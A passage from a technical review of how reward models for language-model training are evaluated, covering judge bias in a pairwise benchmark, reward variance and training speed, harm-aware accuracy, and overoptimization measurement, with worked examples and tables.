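The V2 team's labelling process could produce such a habit. Annotators followed written guidelines for each pair and checked facts with a search engine, and about three-quarters of the pairs had an objective answer. Creative writing made up only 4% of the prompts. At the large-scale stage, the team used an early V2 reward model to choose which pairs to relabel, and kept a pair without further checks if the model was confident enough in the existing label. Any odd preference in the early model could therefore survive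 in the training data of all eight V2 models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering can introduce biases, but no experiment has traced the PMDC losses to it.

### How well does the human check answer the charge?

Luo and colleagues' best reply is their human check, in which Claude nearly always agreed with the majority of three researchers. They also told Claude to balance information against readability, so the prompt didn't simply ask for more detail.

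The reply is convincing for the whole ranking but less so for a single model. Claude and the researchers disagreed on 11 of the 200 pairs. The V2 Llama 8B model takes part in a fifth of PMDC's matches, so a representative sample of 200 pairs would include about 40 of its matches, and it would win about ten of them with Claude as the judge. If the disagreements were spread evenly, about two would involve this model. Even if the researchers favoured it in both, it would have about 12 wins, or 30%, and would stay near the bottom. If all 11 involved this model and the researchers favoured it each time, it would have 21 wins, or 52%, and would move to the middle of the ranking. This is unlikely, but Luo and colleagues could rule it out by publishing the human verdicts for each reward model.

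The check also can't detect a preference that Claude and the researchers share, such as one for thorough answers. Whether to call such a preference a bias depends on who will use the answers.

One could use the existing verdicts to estimate how much length matters by comparing how often the V2 models lose when the judge chose the longer answer and when it chose the shorter one. If they lost much more often when it chose the longer answer, the disagreement would be largely about length or something that comes with it. In a stronger experiment, a language model would rewrite both answers in each pair to the same length and layout while keeping their content, and the reward models and human judges would score them again. If the V2 models still lost, presentation could not be the main reason for their losses.

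### What training on the judge's verdicts changed

Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is further evidence of how far the two tests overlap. They retrained an ArmoRM-style reward model on PMDC's verdicts, and its RewardBench 2 score rose slightly. The table breaks down that gain, and the last column converts each change into an approximate number of prompts.

| Domain | Before | After | Change in prompts |
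|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 53.4 | 54.5 | +5 |
| Focus | 64.2 | 58.8 | −27 |
| Math | 51.6 | 56.1 | +8 |
| Precise instruction following | 36.6 | 38.1 | +2 |
| Safety | 78.0 | 76.4 | −7 |
| Ties | 57.0 | 64.1 | +7 |

The retrained model gained most in Math and Ties, which have few prompts, and lost most in Focus, which has the most. If every prompt counted equally, its score would have fallen by about 0.6 points. The Ties figure in this calculation is approximate, because that domain's score also depends on the gaps between answers. The gains in Math and Ties are small enough to be chance, but the loss in Focus is less likely to be.

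If PMDC's judge and RewardBench 2's labels measured the same quality, training on 4,500 of the judge's verdicts on difficult pairs should have improved RewardBench 2 scores more clearly than it did. The loss in Focus is at least consistent with a judge that rewards depth and polish, since the wrong answers in that domain are polished essays on a related topic. Luo and colleagues attribute the Focus and Safety losses to the training set's small size and narrow coverage, which is also plausible.

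The starting model was also weak, scoring almost ten points below the published ArmoRM's 66.5 on RewardBench 2, so many kinds of extra data might have improved it. The experiment also has no control group. Training a second copy on 4,500 randomly chosen pairs, again with Claude as the judge, would show whether the loss in Focus comes from Claude's preferences or from using only extreme disagreements.

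## Why can a more accurate reward model be worse to train on?

Even with perfect labels and a fair sample of answer pairs, accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores two answers, which affects how fast a policy learns. It also counts every wrong ordering as equally bad, although some mistakes ruin a policy and others make no difference. Most of the theory on this concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which make answers that score above the policy's average more probable and the others less probable.

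### Equal accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the problem in a setting where they knew the true reward exactly. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and randomly reversed a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten then played the part of the truth in turn, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

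share = (Q_substitute − Q_start) / (Q_truth − Q_start)

Q is a policy's average score according to the "true" reward model. The three values of Q are for the policy optimized with the substitute reward model, the starting policy, and the policy optimized with the "true" reward model.

The rank correlation between a substitute's accuracy on RewardBench data and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Policies from equally accurate reward models still differed considerably. Wen and colleagues also ranked the nine policies and averaged the reciprocal rank of the one from the most accurate substitute. This average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. It would be 1 if the most accurate substitute always produced the best policy, and 0.31 if the substitute were chosen at random. Policy quality should have been easy to predict from accuracy here, because the reward models differed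 mainly in how many wrong labels they had learned from.

If a reward model's score were the true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed, two reward models with the same accuracy would mislead a policy to the same degree. Pairwise accuracy would equal ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. An accuracy of 75% would mean a correlation of 0.71, so an answer that scored one standard deviation higher would be 0.71 standard deviations better on average. Wen and colleagues derived a relationship of this kind and found that their reward models didn't follow it, which suggests that the errors were more systematic than random noise.

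They also found that the most predictive test pairs depend on how the reward model is used. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted results best when the better answer in each pair was of middling quality and the other was poor. For PPO, it predicted results best when the better answer was very good and the other was middling. PPO changes the policy more, so the answers the reward model has to judge improve during training.

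### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified a second property that affects training. Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the answers that a given policy writes to a given prompt:

reward variance = average of [r(x, y) − r̄(x)]²

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, r̄(x) is the policy's average score on that prompt, and the outer average weights each answer by how often the policy generates it. The result equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers to x drawn at random from the policy.

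Unlike accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, reward variance depends on the policy. A reward model may score good essays far above gibberish, but if the policy never writes gibberish, that gap adds nothing to the variance. Doubling every score also quadruples the variance, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

### Three answers and two reward models

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers (excellent, adequate and wrong), and two reward models score them. The strict model scores the adequate answer almost as low as the wrong one, while the lenient model scores it almost as high as the excellent one. The last two columns show how often two different policies produce each answer before training.

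| Answer | Strict model | Lenient model | Strong policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 49% | 2% |
| Adequate | −0.8 | 0.8 | 49% | 49% |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2% | 49% |

Both reward models order the answers correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. Their scores also span the same range, so rescaling by the lowest and highest score wouldn't change anything.

The strong policy's average score under the lenient model is 0.49 × 1.0 + 0.49 × 0.8 − 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.862. The reward variance is

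0.49 × (1.0 − 0.862)² + 0.49 × (0.8 − 0.862)² + 0.02 × (−1.0 − 0.862)² = 0.08

Under the strict model, the same calculation gives 0.82, ten times as much.

To see how this affects training, take the simplest mathematical model of a policy, which has one adjustable number per answer. The higher an answer's number is relative to the others, the more often the policy writes that answer. Policy-gradient training changes each number at the rate

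probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

With the strict model, the strong policy's number for the excellent answer rises at a rate of 0.45 and its number for the adequate answer falls at 0.43. With the lenient model, the rates are only 0.07 and 0.03. If we ignore the rare wrong answer, the time needed to reach a given share of excellent answers is inversely proportional to the gap between the scores of the two good answers. That gap is 1.8 for the strict model and 0.2 for the lenient one, so training with the lenient model takes nine times as long.

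For the weak policy, the variances are reversed: 0.08 for the strict model and 0.82 for the lenient one. The weak policy mostly produces adequate or wrong answers, and only the lenient model gives these very different rewards. The weak policy therefore improves much faster at first when trained on the lenient model.

### What Razin and colleagues prove

Their main theorem sets a minimum on the training time needed to raise the policy's average reward by a fixed amount:

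time ≥ constant / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The average is over the training prompts and uses the policy before training. The theorem holds whether "reward" means the reward model's own scores or the true quality. If the reward variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows by a factor of ten.

Low reward variance slows training because the algorithm adjusts the policy by following the gradient, and low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient also can't grow quickly and speed up training after the first few steps, because the quantities that control its growth are small too.

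The theorem guarantees slow progress when variance is low, but it doesn't guarantee fast progress, or progress towards anything good, when variance is high. It also gives little indication of how many steps a real run will take, because its constant includes a division by eight times the square of the maximum answer length, which is more than two million for answers of up to 512 tokens. The theorem identifies variance as the property to look at, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters in practice.

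A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes a given improvement take arbitrarily long, while some almost completely inaccurate one produces it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good answer far above the rest and ranks all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. Training is still fast because it only has to find the one good answer, and the wide gap in scores makes that easy.

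Beyond this extreme case, the full version of the theorem shows that nearly every level of accuracy includes both fast and slow reward models, so it doesn't imply that accuracy is bad for training. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, much as in the three-answer example. These two theorems use the simple model with one adjustable number per answer, while the main theorem also covers ordinary language models. All three assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

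### Slow but accurate reward models in practice

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. Because human judgments would have been expensive, they used scores from the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained five reward models that differed in where their preference pairs came from. Some pairs contained answers by the Pythia policy, and the others came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed closer together, which kept the ranking perfect but lowered the variance.

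| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
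| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained a policy on each reward model with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute, and repeated every run three times. True reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model whose scores had been squeezed together than with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised true reward more than training on ArmoRM itself, even though true reward was measured by ArmoRM's scores.

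After one pass, reward variance had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on UltraFeedback answers had a correlation of −0.54. An average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.83. But there were only six reward models, and two unrelated rankings of six would reach 0.71 about one time in fifteen.

Comparing the five ordinary reward models also can't separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy on the policy's own answers, because both measures rank the models in the same order. Only the squeezed model separates the two, and nobody would build such a model in practice. The experiment shows that low variance can make a perfectly accurate reward model worse to train on, but it is weaker evidence that variance explains the differences between reward models people actually use.

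The advantage of the imperfect reward models was also temporary. With longer training on them, the true reward levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward while moving less far from their starting point.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one raises their variance, but in preliminary tests this didn't change the pattern. Razin and colleagues point out that a training run estimates the gradient from a limited sample of answers. When the true gradient is tiny, the estimate can be mostly noise, and larger scores amplify the noise along with the gradient.

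### The best reward model depends on the policy

Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Different policies gained most from different reward models, and the most accurate one wasn't always the best. High reward variance didn't guarantee the largest gain either. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest reward variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest increase in the reward being optimized, but not in true reward, because it was too inaccurate.

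Low reward variance may explain the lineage effect in the RewardBench 2 experiments, where reward models built on Llama were good at picking Tulu's best answers but trained poor Tulu policies. These reward models may rank Tulu's answers correctly but give them similar scores. Computing the variance of their rewards on Tulu's answers would test this without further training. If that variance were as high as it is for the Tulu-based reward models, low variance could not explain the effect.

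### Errors that help

Reward variance describes the start of training, and a policy that improves quickly at first can then stall. With the lenient model, the weak policy's number for the adequate answer initially rises 20 times as fast as its number for the excellent one, mainly because the policy writes adequate answers much more often. Soon it writes adequate answers almost all the time, and excellent ones drop below 1% before they recover. With the strict model, the weak policy improves slowly at first, but it comes to write mostly excellent answers more than a hundred times sooner than with the lenient model.

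If the lenient model's scores are the true qualities, then the strict model scores the adequate answer far too low, and this error helps the policy in the long run. Pairwise accuracy reflects neither the error nor its benefit, since the strict model still orders all three answers correctly.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) builds on this idea to classify reward errors. It comes from the same Princeton group as the work on reward variance.

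| Error | When it applies | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Always a risk | Harmful: the policy may learn the bad answer |
| A bad answer gets a middling score | The policy writes it more often than the best answer | Harmful: training can stall around it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | The answer is not the best one | Usually harmless: the policy moves away from it anyway |
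| An answer gets a wrong score, high or low | The policy almost never writes it | Harmless: it barely affects the gradient |
| A mediocre answer gets a low score | The policy writes it more often than the best answer | Can help: the policy doesn't get stuck on it |

The central theorem, which covers the last row, compares training on the true reward with training on a copy that gives the mediocre answer the lowest possible score. As the best answer becomes rarer in the starting policy, the extra time needed to train on the true reward grows without limit. However, the proven ratio between the two times grows slowly. If the best answer's starting probability is p, training takes at least a time proportional to p^(−14/13) on the true reward and at most a time proportional to p^(−1) on the altered one. Making the best answer 1,000 times rarer therefore raises the guaranteed ratio by a factor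 of only 1.7, though the actual ratio may grow faster.

The theorem also assumes that learning about one answer doesn't affect the others. Real language models generalize, so training on adequate answers might also make excellent ones more likely. Shang and colleagues show that mediocre answers are less likely to trap the policy when they resemble the best answer, and more likely to when training on the two moves the policy in opposite directions.

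Some evidence of such stalling comes from real language models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each instruction, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the policy already followed one instruction much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one. In the same setting, the all-or-nothing reward taught it both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

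### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy treats all of these errors alike. Shang and colleagues propose a variant, harm-aware accuracy, that forgives some of the errors likely to be harmless. A test item counts as correct if

highest score among the rejected answers < the larger of (score of the chosen answer, policy's average score on the prompt)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 0.1, the rejected answer 0.2, and the policy's own answers 0.5 on average. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because both answers score below the policy's average and training would therefore push the policy away from the rejected one. To estimate the average, a tester samples answers from the policy (Shang and colleagues used ten per prompt) and has the reward model score them, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

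The measure can excuse too many errors. A reward model that scored every test answer below the policy's average would get 100% even if it ordered every pair backwards. But when a policy's own answers score very low, the rule excuses almost no errors. This happened with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for which the two kinds of accuracy were nearly identical.

Shang and colleagues trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, again using RLOO and treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. The table gives the rank correlations, recalculated from the published results, between each kind of accuracy and the gain in true reward. The last two columns show how much of the best available gain a team would lose by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy of each kind.

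| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, accuracy | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy does better for the two Llama policies and makes little difference to the correlation for the other two. With 13 reward models, each correlation has a standard error of almost 0.3, so even the Llama results are only suggestive. The zero losses are also weaker evidence than they look, because the same reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, was the best choice for both Llama policies. Another version of the measure, which gives more weight to answers the policy is likely to write, didn't help consistently.

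Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations remain weak and that reliable evaluation of reward models is still an open problem. They suggest this is because a ranking of answers contains little information about how much better one answer is than another, and because test sets often lack the kinds of prompts and answers that come up in training.

The reward model InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ordered 82.8% of the test pairs correctly and produced the largest gain of all 13 reward models for the OLMo policy, but it made the smaller Llama policy and the Qwen policy much worse than before training. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained version of that Llama policy to the untrained one on less than 1% of prompts, compared with 63% for OLMo. Harm-aware accuracy did little to predict this difference, since it was 85.0% for the Llama policy and 85.4% for OLMo.

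### RewardBench 2 and the choice of yardstick

Eleven of the 13 reward models have an official RewardBench 2 score. Across these, the rank correlation between that score and the gain in true reward is −0.41 for the larger Llama policy, −0.35 for the smaller one, −0.86 for OLMo and 0.33 for Qwen. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, never ranks higher than tenth of 13.

These figures depend on which model defines true quality. Shang and colleagues repeated the comparison for the smaller Llama policy after swapping two models, so that a Skywork V2 model measured true quality and ArmoRM was one of the reward models used for training. The correlation with RewardBench 2 scores was then 0.46, and the five other Skywork V2 models in the comparison took the first five places. A policy seems to score higher when the model measuring its quality is related to the reward model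 it was trained on.

A GPT-4 judge, which belongs to neither family, gives a correlation of −0.38 for the same Llama policy. This is close to the ArmoRM result, so the negative correlation isn't just a product of how ArmoRM scores responses. But the win rates behind the GPT-4 correlation all lie between 69% and 76%, apart from the collapsed InternLM policy, and each has a standard error of about two points. The experiments support the claim that RewardBench 2 scores don't predict policy-gradient results well, but not the stronger claim that higher scores lead to worse policies.

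### Measuring overoptimization

Another way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy on it and observe how far its scores diverge from true quality. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, a policy's reward almost always keeps rising during training, while its true quality often rises at first and then falls. To study this without constant human judging, Gao and colleagues introduced a set-up in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges. The gold model labels the training data for smaller reward models and then scores the policies trained on them.

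*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score during training as the degree of overoptimization. If the reward model's score rises by 3 points and the gold score by 1, on the same scale, the gap is 2.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used the degree of overoptimization to compare ways of building a benchmark. They wanted a benchmark whose scores would show which reward models a policy could exploit, and they reached three recommendations:

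- The chosen and rejected answers should differ as little as possible in anything except correctness.
- Each reward model should face many comparisons across a wide range of chosen and rejected answers.
- The answers should come from a variety of language models.

The second recommendation is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy became a better predictor with more answers per prompt, even when the labelling budget stayed the same. RewardBench 2 partly follows the last two recommendations, since it has four answers per prompt, drawn from many sources. PPE's questions with checkable answers meet the first recommendation well but not the third, because all 32 answers to a question come from the same language model.

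Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark only to predict overoptimization. When a benchmark's scores tracked overoptimization extremely closely, they tracked some measures of policy performance less well. Low reward variance could be one reason. A reward model that gives the policy's answers nearly the same score hardly changes the policy, so its own score and the gold score both stay almost flat and the gap between them stays small. Suppose one reward model raises its own score by 0.2 points and the gold score by 0.1, while another raises them by 3 points and 1 point. The first shows far less overoptimization, even though the second trains the better policy. The degree of overoptimization is therefore more informative when reported with the gold score the policy reached.

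### What carries over to best-of-N and DPO

The results on reward variance apply only to policy-gradient training. For best-of-N, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its scores are, because its top-scoring answer is always the best one in the sample. The strict and lenient models would pick the same answer every time.

Reward models that put the answers in the same order would also train identical policies with DPO in PPE's set-up, which uses only that order. Razin and colleagues leave open which properties of a reward model matter for DPO and similar methods in general.

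Shang and colleagues' list of harmless and helpful errors doesn't carry over to DPO or best-of-N either. Underrating an adequate answer can speed up policy-gradient training, but if the answer then ranks below a wrong one, DPO may train on a mislabeled pair. Errors on answers that the policy rarely writes are harmless in the theory, but they can affect best-of-N when N is large, as happened on PPE's programming questions.

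Ordinary accuracy doesn't fully predict best-of-N results, which depend only on the answer the reward model ranks first. A reward model that swaps the excellent and adequate answers orders two of the three pairs correctly, and so does one that swaps the adequate and wrong answers. Both have an accuracy of 67%, but when all three answers are in the sample, the first model picks the adequate answer and the second picks the excellent one.
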